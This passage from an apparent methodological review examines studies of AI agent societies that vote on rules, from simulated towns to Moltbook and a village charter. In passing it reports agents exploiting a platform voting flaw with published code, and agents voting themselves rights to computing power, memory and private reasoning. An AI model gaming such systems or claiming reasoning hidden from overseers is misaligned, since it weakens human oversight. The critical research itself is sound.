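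The unpublished repeats make it unlikely that chance explains everything. If each world had two equally likely outcomes and ran three times, all three runs of a given world would match one time in four, and all five worlds would show such a match only about once in a thousand tries. So if each configuration had at least three runs, the choice of model probably explains much of the difference between order in the Claude world and collapse in the Grok world.

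This calculation assumes that the runs were correctly judged to match. Akkil and colleagues assigned the outcome labels themselves, using deliberately coarse definitions, so two runs with very different laws could get the same label. They also gave the GPT-5-mini world a label that requires an intact population, although all ten agents died. The published results provide no evidence on whether groups of the same model adopt different rules when they start again.

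They also claim that outcomes cluster around a few distinct end states, but they observed five worlds and gave each a different label, which can't show clustering. They further claim that they can tell from the first week how a world will end. Since every world had a different mix of models, the first week may simply reflect which models are running. A better test would compare several worlds with the same model and check whether those that differed in the first week still differed in the second.

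Some other conditions changed along with the model or could change between repeats:

- The Grok agents ran on a version of the model without reasoning. In Rehm's fishery, groups with extended reasoning passed far more of their proposals.
- The town receives live New York weather and current news, and its agents can search the internet. The five worlds had the same weather and news schedule, but a repeat in another month would have different news unless the researchers switched the feeds off or replayed them.
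- The researchers used each vendor's default temperature, so even a rerun with the same news would involve fresh randomness.

Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which built the platform and has its own framework for running groups of agents. They conclude that developers should test and restrict whole populations of agents rather than single models. They may well be right, but their company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and dramatic differences between vendors' models attract attention to its platform. Publishing every run would largely answer that concern.

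### How deaths change the voting rule

Akkil and colleagues list removal by vote as one of the two ways an agent can die. Seven agents died in the mixed world, but the paper doesn't report how many of them the other agents voted out or describe the debate over any removal. This is a serious gap in a study of self-government, because each removal changes who votes afterward.

If the 70% threshold applies to living agents, deaths also reduce the number of opponents needed to block a proposal. Blocking takes four opponents when ten agents are alive, three when seven to nine are alive, two when four to six are alive, and one when only three are alive. The three agents who planned for Lux would therefore have needed unanimity, although no one had amended the threshold.

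A death can also let a law pass without any agent changing its vote. For example, a proposal with six supporters and four opponents fails with 60% support. If two of the opponents starve, the same six supporters make up 75% of the living agents, and the proposal passes. The law then stays in force unless the survivors repeal it. Two runs of the same model could therefore end with different constitutions because different agents failed to recharge and died.

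### Familiar models in a mixed population

The mixed world had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. In a post on the company's website, Akkil and colleagues suggest that such a mixture may partly hold back runaway escalation. But in their breakdown, the three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 219 violations, slightly more than the 205 crimes that three agents would have committed at the average pace of the ten in the Gemini world. The mixed world was less violent overall mostly because it had fewer Gemini agents.

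Even those three agents differed greatly. Flora committed 114 violations, Mira 102 and Anchor only three, although Anchor's role description explicitly encourages physical confrontation. A model's average violation rate can therefore depend heavily on which roles it plays.

Grok agents changed more than the others. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in the Grok world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of law-abiding neighbours, and events in the Grok world make some effect of neighbours plausible. Violence started there within hours, when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor punched back. In the mixed world, Blackbox ran on Grok again, but Anchor ran on Gemini. Blackbox would get into fewer fights if its victims didn't hit back. However, the comparison is between three roles in one run and ten roles in another.

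The evidence that badly behaved agents corrupted the Claude agents is weaker. It consists of three acts by Kade, which threatened Flora once and stole from it twice after Flora burned down Kade's home. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world and 4,122 in the mixed one, so three offences spread at random across those actions would all fall in the mixed world one time in three. The three acts also formed a single episode, which makes them closer to one event than to three. Kade complained about the fires in its message to Flora, so the obvious explanation is that it was retaliating, which isn't the same as adopting Flora's norms.

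The mixed world's crime count rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime may have reached saturation or that the agents developed some restraint. The deaths of seven agents are a simpler explanation, since the count stopped rising when they died, according to alphai.cz.

### Constitutions that the designers choose

In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) varied the constitution and kept the models the same. Each society had 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. They met for ten sessions, with a budget crisis in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth. The agents' personas included traumas, hidden agendas and phrases that could make them lose their composure.

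The design had two electoral systems, two charters and two styles of debate, for eight possible combinations. Srinivasan and Patapati report results for three, all with first-past-the-post elections, so they offer no evidence on whether proportional representation matters. They ran each combination with a "small number" of seeds, which they don't specify. The table gives averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

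| Charter and debate | Power-seeking score | Policy stability | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 ± 0.21 | 0.40 ± 0.12 | 2.0 ± 1.0 |
| Charter of principles, free debate | 0.92 ± 0.14 | 0.65 ± 0.09 | 6.0 ± 1.5 |
| Charter of principles, mediator | 0.45 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 9.0 ± 0.8 |

Unlike the published results from the town, these figures include the variation between runs, and the differences between set-ups are large compared with that variation. A group's initial constitution can therefore substantially affect how it governs. However, a program calculates the power-seeking score by scanning speeches, bills and media reports for certain kinds of language. The prompts for the legislators and the prime minister contain the charter of principles, including instructions to include minorities and put public welfare first, so some of the improvement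 may be a change in vocabulary. The results also don't include a mediator with the minimal charter, so they can't show whether mediation works without the principles.

The number of policies varied less between runs with a mediator, so mediation may make groups more predictable, but the count alone doesn't show whether the nine policies in one run resembled the nine in another. The designers also fixed each charter in advance. To test for path dependence, they could have let the agents amend the charters after a few sessions and checked whether societies that started with different charters converged.

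### Texts that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, simulates agents that look for food, exchange energy and reproduce. A run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasts up to 3,000 time steps, but each agent lives for at most 100. Agents can influence later generations by leaving written texts on the ground, which others can read, edit, carry away or destroy. The agents hold no binding votes, and no software enforces what they write.

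In one run, a political conflict lasted longer than any of its participants. At step 2,603, an agent left a text ordering everyone to report to a command hub. Others answered with calls for autonomy, including one titled "freedom manifesto final" at step 2,707. By then, every agent alive when the first order appeared had died. At step 2,790, a new text threatened to destroy any unauthorised collaboration. Later agents had not seen the dispute begin, but they could have learned of it from messages as well as from the texts.

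The researchers ran eight versions of the simulation with five random seeds each, for 40 runs in total. In one version, agents could write texts but not read any. These groups had the least collective memory and division of labour, and they split into more communities, 16.6 on average. Yet their populations lasted longer, an average of 2,251 steps compared with 1,671 in the main version, possibly because agents had less to think about.

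The paper says that chains of texts create path dependence because early texts constrain and channel later ones. This is plausible, and the researchers found long chains in which agents extended earlier work, though another language model reconstructed the links after the runs. But a long chain shows only that agents reuse texts. Two runs could build long chains from different beginnings and still end with much the same rules about sharing food.

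Their data could support a more direct test. If early texts make societies diverge, the five runs in which agents could read them should differ more from one another than the five in which they couldn't. The researchers compare the averages of the two versions but not the variation in the rules that emerged. They could test this better by placing an order to obey in some new runs and a declaration of autonomy in others, then checking which ideas remained after 1,000 steps, or at least ten full lifetimes.

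### House rules among coding agents

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents one shared machine for running programs, but no constitution and no instruction to build a society. Each agent had to rebuild a computer program without seeing its source code. The agents bid credits for time on the machine, could negotiate in private, and then voted on the order of access. A run covered up to four tasks in a row, and the agents kept their memories from one task to the next.

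The prompt made bids the main basis for deciding, but some groups added their own rules. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, because all the others could apply the rule without further discussion. Another agent later cited this rule as the established tie-break. Other agents made standing agreements to take turns, and some kept a promise even when breaking it would have got them a better place.

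Newer and larger models did this more often. Claude Opus 5 agents made or cited rules in 19% of negotiation rounds, while GPT-5.6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b agents never did. Agents needed memory to make personal arrangements. With GLM-5.3, they formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they could remember earlier rounds and in none when they couldn't. In *TerraLingua*, agents could preserve an agreement in a text on the ground, but here an agreement lasted only as long as agents remembered it.

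Many of these arrangements didn't last a whole run. Coalitions and favours became rarer as agents raised their bids against one another. After every task, each agent wrote a report that prompted it to drop strategies that hadn't worked, which may have contributed to this decline.

An early advantage also lasted longer with some models than with others. In one experiment, one of the five agents started with 1,500 credits instead of 1,000. With GLM-5.3, this agent got first place in 45% of rounds while it still had most of its budget and in 11% once it had spent most of it, below the 20% expected by chance. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 84% and 53%.

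The study covers eight models and more than 1,500 trajectories, each following the work on a single task. If every agent's task counts separately, a full run produces 20 trajectories, so the total could come from as few as 75 independent groups, spread over many models and settings. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues report how often each kind of behaviour occurred but not how many groups settled on the same rule.

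Tie-break rules would be a good place to look for path dependence. Putting the lowest number first works as well for the group as putting the highest first, much like the choice of letter in the naming game, but each rule favours different agents. If different groups adopted different rules and both rules lasted, early chance events would be a likely cause. If every group put the lowest number first, the rule would probably come from the model's habits, even if later agents cited it as precedent.

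## Rule-making among agents on open platforms

Researchers write the first rules of a simulated town and can restart it, but nobody can rerun an open platform, where thousands of people send in agents with different models, prompts and purposes. Open platforms are useful for studying rule-making because no experimenter asks the agents to vote on rules. However, their records contain far more discussion of rules than rules the agents adopted.

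### Governance talk on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit, that opened in late January 2026. People can post only through an agent. Agents can post, comment, vote on posts and create communities called submolts. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied a public archive of 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 28 January to 5 February. They conclude that the agents spontaneously developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days.

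The evidence for governance comes from a keyword search by Zhang and colleagues, who searched every post and comment for terms in ten categories. Governance had the most mentions, with 99,952, just ahead of the economy with 99,379. If no post or comment was counted twice, about 21% of all posts and comments on the site mentioned governance.

A keyword search can't distinguish an agent that proposes a rule from one that merely discusses democracy, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their search may overcount or undercount. Their separate search for cryptocurrency terms flagged 55.5% of posts, partly because the platform's name contains one of the terms. Copying can also distort the count. Just over half of the comments were exact duplicates, and one text appeared 10,637 times. If that text contained a single governance keyword, it would supply more than a tenth of the governance count.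 The ten most active agents wrote 48% of all comments, while the median agent never replied to anyone. So the total is weak evidence of what the 27,269 agents had in common.

Zhang and colleagues also describe three phases. In the "tribal bonding" phase, on the first two days, agents introduced themselves and identity mentions reached 47–67%. In the "institution building" phase, on days 3 and 4, talk about governance and the economy rose. In the "stable society" phase, from day 5, governance stood at 33%, the economy at 37% and tribal identity at 14%.

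Moltbook's population changed almost completely over these phases, so the pattern may not show a society maturing. The platform had 149 agents on 30 January, the archive's third day, and more than 27,000 six days later. Comparing the phases therefore means comparing the posts of a few early arrivals with those of a huge crowd of newcomers. A better test would be to follow the agents that joined first and check whether they moved from introductions to governance. The "stable" phase also lasted at most five days before the data ended.

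Zhang and colleagues doubt that much of this activity was social, and call it an "illusion of sociality". Only 4.1% of the links between agents were reciprocal, 47.3% of submolts died within an hour of their creation, and 88.8% of comments responded to the original post rather than to another comment. If an agent posts a draft rule, a critic comments, the author replies with new wording, and the critic accepts it, the acceptance is a reply to a reply. Only 0.09% of comments, roughly 300, were at that depth or deeper, so agents can't have revised many rules by discussing a draft in its own thread, though they could have done so in a series of new posts.

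The most developed shared text was probably the five tenets of Crustafarianism, which agents were free to ignore. This lobster-themed religion had a submolt with 51 subscribers.

### The rules that bind on Moltbook

A count of governance talk doesn't show whether agents proposed, ratified or enforced any particular rule. Moltbook's voting system would also be a poor way to ratify one. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 for every agent in the archive. One agent published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 vote requests at once. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, among 13.7% of agents, and the largest family of names had 141 agents. If one owner controlled all 141 and each had one vote, that owner could outvote most of the groups that researchers have simulated. *Form Without Function* (2026)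 also found that votes on Moltbook carry little information.

The platform does have binding rules, but the agents didn't vote for them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that an agent must solve a CAPTCHA before it can post, and that ranking systems and feeds determine which instructions and ideas agents encounter. Whoever designs the feed has some of the power of an agenda-setter. *Form Without Function* found that when agents' instructions changed, hard constraints altered their behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. Posting volume, spam and upvote rates changed with the instructions, but the agents' sycophantic tone and uniform vocabulary didn't, which suggests those come from the models. An amendment that agents merely recommend to one another would presumably work like soft guidance.

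*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats enforced rules as part of what makes a group of agents a society. On this view, agents that meet on the open internet without shared norms or a way to resolve disputes aren't a society, however often they interact. A platform that enforces disclosure or penalises manipulation can turn them into one. Moltbook might count as a society because of its operators' rules, even if its agents never agreed on any.

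There is better evidence that agents on Moltbook have norms. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they converged on the habits of particular communities and objected when others broke them, even across community boundaries. An objection is more informative than a governance keyword because it shows that one agent expects something of another. Objections are also consistent with the shallow threads, since each takes only one comment. But agents usually withdrew from conflicts instead of escalating them, so if an agent ignored an objection, the others probably just stopped replying.

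### The charter of a Californian village

In June 2026, agents with known owners worked on a "living constitution" at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Northern California. *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* (Kosters, Law and Vendrov, 2026) is the organisers' own account. Residents could claim a personal agent that read the village calendar, answered questions and negotiated introductions with other agents, and by 27 June there were 239 agents. One resident, Oshyan, built a public forum called Agent Commons, where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on the constitution.

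Kosters and colleagues don't mention a vote on this constitution, quote any of its rules, or describe a procedure for changing it. They also don't say whether an agent or the forum's builder first suggested writing one. *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, describes a charter that agents drafted spontaneously and kept revising, but doesn't mention a vote either. So there is evidence that the agents drafted and revised a charter, but not that they ratified it or that anyone had to obey it.

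Binding rules would have been useful on at least two occasions. The agents used up credits that the whole village shared, a real version of the fishery problem. On 18 June, according to Huxiu, an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging and selling the forum's discussions. Other agents objected, and the two sides argued for several rounds. Neither account describes a rule that settled either matter. If the charter's revision history shows that a clause on credits or on selling content was added after these events, that would suggest the agents were responding to experience as well as drawing on what their models already knew about constitutions.

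A vote would have raised the question of who counts as a voter. On 13 June, two apparently different agents, FollowtheFlowers and Agent Plaza 03, replied in the same discussion, but Huxiu reports that both replies came from one account.

People had set up nearly everything around the charter, including the agents' software, their starting skills and the forum. About twenty residents also wrote policies for how their agents should negotiate. The organisers encouraged residents to ask their usual chatbot for a summary of what it knew about them, then edit the summary and give it to their village agent. The agents that worked on the charter may therefore have started with very different ideas of what their owners wanted.

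The village's best-recorded collective decisions were about money. In a separate system called Simocracy, residents created 82 personas, or Sims, to judge proposals for a community fund. Edge City's *What Can My Agent Do?*, a guide for residents, describes making a Sim as a five-minute interview. Each Sim could have its own "constitution", meaning that persona's values rather than a group's rules. In each of ten rounds, the participating Sims separately estimated how much value a project would gain from different amounts of money, and an optimiser combined the estimates to allocate $1,000. A public ledger recorded all ten decisions. The funded projects included 3D printer filament and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets.

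The Sims chose only projects, though, using a decision method the designers had already set. The Sims' owners didn't confirm the final allocation before it entered the ledger, which Kosters and colleagues consider inadequate for more consequential decisions. The ten rounds could still show some effect of earlier decisions on later ones. For example, an early grant for filament might make a later proposal for the same workshop more or less valuable.

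In a plan published before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that agents would develop stable conventions within the first week, such as how to introduce themselves and give credit, and that these would stay local to pockets of the village. Kosters and colleagues don't report whether this happened. Edge Esmeralda also promised an anonymised dataset of agent interactions and governance decisions by September 2026, which could be used to test the prediction.

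### Charters that claim to bind their members

Noopolis, from March 2026, is much closer to a group that amends its own binding rules, but the evidence comes from its developer. According to the developer, 99 agents on a GitHub-based platform received a prompt to design governance for a self-governing AI collective. They debated over 24 cycles, and software marked a proposal as ratified once it reached a supermajority. The agents gave themselves four rights: to computing power, to keep their memories, to stay silent and to keep their reasoning private. The right to private reasoning reportedly passed by 31 votes to 12. A coding agent then turned the constitution into an 880-line Python program, which the developer reviewed and merged.

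During the drafting, the agents cut the quorum for amendments from 25% of active citizens to 20%. With the 97 active citizens that the developer lists, the quorum fell from 24 votes to 19. Since an amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast, as few as 13 agents could now change the constitution, down from 16. A change like this could affect every later vote. However, the program's published status report shows no pending proposals and no active amendments, so it doesn't document the finished system changing a rule. The developer also had a role in merging the code, and so could have blocked the result.

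World A's *Agent Charter* (2026), by contrast, requires a 90% supermajority to amend it. If each of ten agents independently approves a proposal with probability 0.6, it passes 5% of the time at this threshold, compared with 38% at the simulated town's 70%. Such a high threshold should make reruns more alike, because nearly all would keep most of the founding text. It would also give whoever wrote that text a lasting advantage. According to a comment at the top of the charter, an addition came from a dialogue between a human and an agent that called itself DS, so the charter's wording may not have come only from members' votes.

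Controlled experiments still provide better-documented cases of agents amending rules that bind them. In Rehm's fishery, for example, a reader can follow a law from its proposal and ballots to its code and its effect on the catch, and no open platform described here has a comparable record.

### What a single history can show

Measuring divergence requires at least two runs, and Moltbook and the village have each had only one. If the village's charter had banned the sale of forum posts, we couldn't tell whether a second village would have done the same. A second village would also have different residents and agents, so it wouldn't count as a replicate even by the loosest usual definition.

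The agents' owners add a source of variation that laboratory groups don't have. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study of Moltbook users, found that users mostly influenced their agents through prompts, source material and constraints, without controlling individual posts. One user's agent described this as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". That user had built the agent around promotion and reach, so any rule it proposed about advertising might well reflect the owner's interests. An owner can also rewrite an agent's prompt halfway through a debate, and the other agents would see only that its position had suddenly changed.

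*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) argues that without a way to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour, nobody can distinguish a community formed by agents from a bot farm coordinated by people. It proposes combining several signals, since different kinds of human influence leave different traces. Zhang and colleagues found one such trace in the daily timing of posts, which peaked during North American and European business hours.

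Records from a single history can still establish the order of events. If agents credited one another before a charter required it, the requirement codified an existing norm. If they started the day after, the rule is a plausible cause, as with the hard constraints on Moltbook. However, a wave of new agents arriving that same day could produce a similar jump in crediting.

A forum's logs can also show who proposes rules. If most of a charter came from three agents, or from agents whose owners had built the forum, calling it the work of 239 agents would be misleading. To check whether agents obey a rule, a researcher needs a record of what they did as well as what they wrote. The researcher could then count how often agents broke the rule before and after its adoption, and check whether those that broke it faced any consequence.

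Moltbook has only one history, but its thousands of submolts also allow some comparison. *MoltNet* found that norms differ between communities and that hostile early posts in a thread are followed by more conflict in later replies. Both findings are what we'd expect if early events shape later ones. But norms may also differ because agents choose which communities to join, and a divisive topic can provoke hostility throughout a thread without the early posts causing the later conflict. The platform's operators could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning new agents to submolts and varying the first few posts they see.

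## Checks on what these simulations can show

Researchers can rerun a simulation, unlike a village or an open platform, but every rerun repeats the designers' choices of wording, model and procedure. If one of those choices produced the result, rerunning the simulation will produce it again. Several recent studies have therefore tested agent simulations from outside. These studies weren't about voted constitutions, so their implications for voted rules are mostly inferred.

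### How much the format of a prompt matters

Ye, Cao and colleagues reported the persona effect in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), which predates the study described above. They used the same prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs of each version at a temperature of 0.3. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was written as a bulleted list instead of prose, though most researchers would treat the two formats as interchangeable. The figures for the other three models nearly match those given above.

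The persona's format also changed how agents treated a program that always cooperates. An agent earns 5 points a round by defecting against this program and 3 by cooperating, so two agents' scores can differ by at most 2 points a round. GPT-5.2 agents given the persona as a table earned 2.00 points a round more than those given it as prose, so the table group must have defected, and the prose group cooperated, in practically every round.

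The way the software records unreadable replies needs checking. If it can't read an agent's reply after a retry, it records a defection, so a format that caused more garbled replies would make agents look more selfish. Voting simulations also need a default for unreadable ballots. Under a rule that counts only the ballots cast, a ballot recorded as a no counts against the proposal, while one recorded as an abstention is left out of the count.

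Most changes of format affect behaviour less. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small open-weight models in five classic experiments. Presenting the same information in another form changed behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the information itself did so in 56 of 111. But the exceptions were large and hard to predict. Reversing the order of the two possible actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. The changed versions had only ten runs each, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

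Audits like these can also give unstable results. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.2 agents ten recommended posts instead of five strengthened echo chambers on a simulated social network, and that the share of agents active in each round made no significant difference. In their October follow-up, they found the opposite for the same model. They may have tested different ranges of each setting in the two papers, and they did not correct the May tests for multiple comparisons.

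These results mainly weaken claims about how often agents adopt a given kind of rule. Niranjani and colleagues' groups nearly always voted for penalties, but this may be true only of the prompts used in that study. The same doubt applies equally to negative findings. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, Llama 3.1 groups went from never forming a convention to always forming one when their persona was changed to a self-interested one.

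A prompt format that stays the same in every run can't explain why ten runs of the public goods game ended with six different combinations of rules. The format probably doesn't explain the effects in Rehm's ballot experiments either, because the voters in each comparison saw the same kind of prompt with only the law or its description changed. Those effects might still be larger or smaller under another format.

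Ye and colleagues distinguish changes to a simulation that belong to the research question from changes that don't. If a group's rules depend on the voting threshold, researchers have learned something about thresholds, but if the rules depend on whether a persona is written with bullet points, they should narrow their claim. Ye and colleagues also ask for more checks as claims get stronger. Researchers need few checks to show that two runs ended with different rules, but many more to show that an early vote caused the difference.

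### Whether agents recognise the experiment

A model trained on accounts of a famous experiment may just reproduce the published result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers. The auditors checked whether agents differed from one another, interacted, remembered earlier events, acted without instructions that pushed them towards the result, and did not recognise what the experiment was testing. They also checked whether researchers compared the results with data on real people. Only 14 simulations met all six conditions.

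To test recognition, the auditors gave the instructions from each simulation to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was and what result to expect. The models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases. They also judged whether each prompt steered agents towards the outcome, and said that 50.6% did. Both rates varied between the kinds of simulation closest to voted constitutions:

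| Kind of simulation | Purpose recognised | Prompt judged to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods and shared resources | 91.2% | 43.0% |
| Norms, institutions and culture | 62.5% | 49.2% |
| Group deliberation and collective choice | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| Open-ended societies | 25.0% | 56.2% |
| All simulations | 65.2% | 50.6% |

The steering figures are much less reliable than the recognition figures. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 72% of all prompts to be steering, while Gemini 3.7 Flash judged only 27% to be. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models agreed moderately with human judges (average kappa 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The rates for open-ended societies come from only about eight simulations with usable prompts.

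The auditors then repeated five published experiments with the suspected flaws removed. One of the originals had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed a fake news story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. In another, agents had seen labels marking friends and enemies. When they had to work this out from conversation, the share of groups of three with "balanced" relationships (for example, two friends with a common enemy) fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Agents also followed the majority less often when they heard its opinions in a discussion instead of reading a count. Messages passed down a chain lost their meaning faster without an instruction to be accurate. In the fifth experiment, a few agents still collected most of the friendships, as in the original.

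Several of these effects shrank but didn't disappear, although the auditors write that such effects often vanish or reverse. The auditors also chose five experiments that each broke at least one of two conditions, on steering and on recognition, so the sample wasn't random. Removing a cue can also remove information. For instance, agents that have to guess who their friends are will sometimes guess wrong, which could lower balance even if recognition played no part.

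A model can recognise an experiment without acting on that recognition. Some agents in the friendship experiment cited the theory under test in their reasoning, so recognition sometimes matters. But in Bin Tareaf's study, whether a model could name the experiment didn't predict how it behaved.

A better test changes the payoffs so that the published result is no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split 100 points and the other can reject the offer, which normally leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf gave the second player 40 points for rejecting, so that player should reject any smaller offer. Only one of the 12 models used 40 as its cutoff, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which puts its cutoff close to the one people use in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10.

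Niranjani and colleagues ran a rough version of this test by changing the public goods game so that contributing destroyed money. Their agents contributed less, with or without a constitution, so they weren't just reciting how people behave in such games. If they had been, they would also have proposed costly punishment, the best-known remedy in the research on people, but no voting group did.

If agents recognise the experiment from their model's training data, that weakens the claim that they invent their institutions. A group that votes for minimum contributions may be reproducing what its model learned from texts about public goods. But agents are about equally likely to recognise the experiment in every run of the same set-up, which should make the resulting rules more alike. Recognition therefore doesn't explain why the rules differ between runs, and the differences may even be smaller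 than they would be on a problem absent from the training data.

### Telling influence from a shared opinion

If six agents running on the same model agree on a rule, they may have persuaded one another, or each may have preferred that rule from the start. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measures how much agents influence one another. An agent holds an opinion from 0 to 100, reads a neighbour's opinion and updates its own. Yang varies only the neighbour's opinion and plots the agent's new opinion against it. The slope of that line is the coupling gain, γ. At 0 the agent ignores its neighbour, and at 1 it adopts the neighbour's opinion completely.

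Among five recent models, γ ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a neighbour's opinion moves from 20 to 80, the Claude agent moves by 9 points and the DeepSeek agent by about 26. Rewording the prompt hardly changed these values. But a number not attributed to anyone had about as much effect as a neighbour's opinion, so γ measures how a model responds to evidence in general, including arbitrary numbers.

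Yang's second test looks at a whole group. Suppose each agent's opinion is a mixture of its neighbours' opinions (with weight γ), the answer the model would give alone (with weight η), and the agent's own starting opinion. If *m*₀ is the group's average at the start and *p* is the model's own answer, the average settles at an *m* that satisfies

*m* = γ*m* + η*p* + (1 − γ − η)*m*₀.

Solving for *m* gives

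*m* = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*, where κ = η/(1 − γ).

Yang starts groups at different averages and plots each group's final average against its starting average. The slope of the resulting line is 1 − κ, so it is near 1 when the group's starting opinions determined the result and near 0 when the model's own answer did. The formula also shows that influence between agents can strengthen the effect of the model's own answer. With η = 0.2, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.6 raises κ from 0.25 to 0.5, because each agent's pull towards that answer also affects the others.

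Groups of all four models tested ended close to their starting average on debatable questions such as remote work and nuclear power, but some moved away from it on settled facts. When they discussed whether the Earth is flat, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended about 46 points below their starting average, the DeepSeek group 18 points below, and the Gemini group almost exactly where it began. Since an opinion can't go below 0, Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Qwen groups ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90.

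A slope near 1 doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another, because a group whose members never changed their minds would also end at its starting average. Showing influence also requires evidence that the members' opinions moved closer together.

Tests with one neighbour can be misleading about groups too. DeepSeek had the highest γ, but its groups stayed divided when six agents debated in ordinary language, while the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged. Yang got much better predictions by measuring how far an agent moved after reading several neighbours' arguments at once. Across 16 models, groups whose agents moved further under this test ended with less disagreement (correlation −0.70, p = 0.008). Researchers should therefore measure how easily voters sway one another in the same kind of debate that precedes the vote.

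Agents can also seem to agree because they are all responding to a cue that the experimenters missed. In the naming game, Bin Tareaf found that agents using five of the models matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. Ashery and colleagues saw few matches at first, so their agents probably weren't just picking the first name. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, agents using the five models took 75 to 129 interactions to form a convention instead of 50. They still settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for that name as well as for the top of the list. Shuffling the proposals separately for each voter would be a simple precaution in a voting experiment.

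Yang's results weaken the claim that a group reached a rule by deliberating when that rule appears in nearly every run, as the penalties do in the gridworld and trading games. They don't weaken the finding that other rules varied, because the model's own answer is the same in every run, so it can't explain the variation.

Yang's group test would also work for voted rules. Researchers could start some public goods groups with a minimum contribution of 2 tokens and others with 10, then let them amend it. If the first groups ended at 6.5 on average and the second at 7.5, the slope would be 1/8, and the starting rule would have had little effect on the final one. A slope near 1 would mean that the starting rule persisted. The voting experiments described earlier each began with one fixed text or none, so they can't provide this comparison.

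### How groups of agents compare with human groups

The main purpose of Bin Tareaf's August 2026 study was to compare agents with people. In its public goods game, four players get 20 points in each of ten rounds, and every point they put in the pool returns 0.4 points to each player. People typically start by contributing about half their points and end at about 15%. Of the 11 models with enough data, eight contributed within ten percentage points of the human level in the first round, a margin Bin Tareaf had set in advance, but none did in the last round. Contributions rose over the game for seven models, stayed the same for three and fell for one. Ten of the 11 models reproduced the human decline less well than a simple program that contributes more when others do.

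The option to punish raises contributions among people. Here it lowered final contributions for four of the nine models that could be compared, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most for the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change for the two that never punished. Bin Tareaf concludes that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people.

Part of the contrast with human groups may arise because most of the models cooperated even without punishment. Eight of the 11 ended the game without it contributing more than three-quarters of their points, so punishment could raise their contributions only a little but could lower them a lot. Human groups usually have a free-rider problem by then. The link between spending on punishment and falling contributions is also only a correlation, and agents may punish more because contributions are already falling.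 The comparison between games with and without the punishment option is more reliable, because only the option differs.

This makes it harder to use simulated votes to predict how a human community would amend its rules, because ratification depends on how members react after several rounds of play, by which point the agents no longer resembled people. It also casts doubt on the idea that voting groups lost much by not adopting costly punishment, although punishment without an agreed standard may work differently from punishment under a written rule.

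The study provides no evidence on whether a group of agents adopted a particular rule or whether the rule then changed what they did. It also provides little evidence about larger models, because every model ran on a single consumer graphics card. The reasoning model completed only part of the programme. The human figures come mostly from participants in Western countries, and the punishment figure comes from a single experiment.

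### What changes when only the rules change

*Artificial Institutions*, the market experiment from August 2026 mentioned earlier, leaves human behaviour aside and tests how much a group's rules matter. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50 points, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, which create 70 + 45 + 5 = 120 points of gains. Each of four models played ten markets of five periods under each of five sets of rules. The table gives the share of the 120 points that agents achieved, for all four models together and for the two that differed most:

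| Rules of exchange | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, matched centrally | 88.6% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Open auction, agents act in turn | 71.5% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 56.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

Who benefited also depended on the rules. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that set prices apparently made generous offers to get them accepted. An agent with the sole right to propose laws might likewise have to give away most of the benefit to get a majority.

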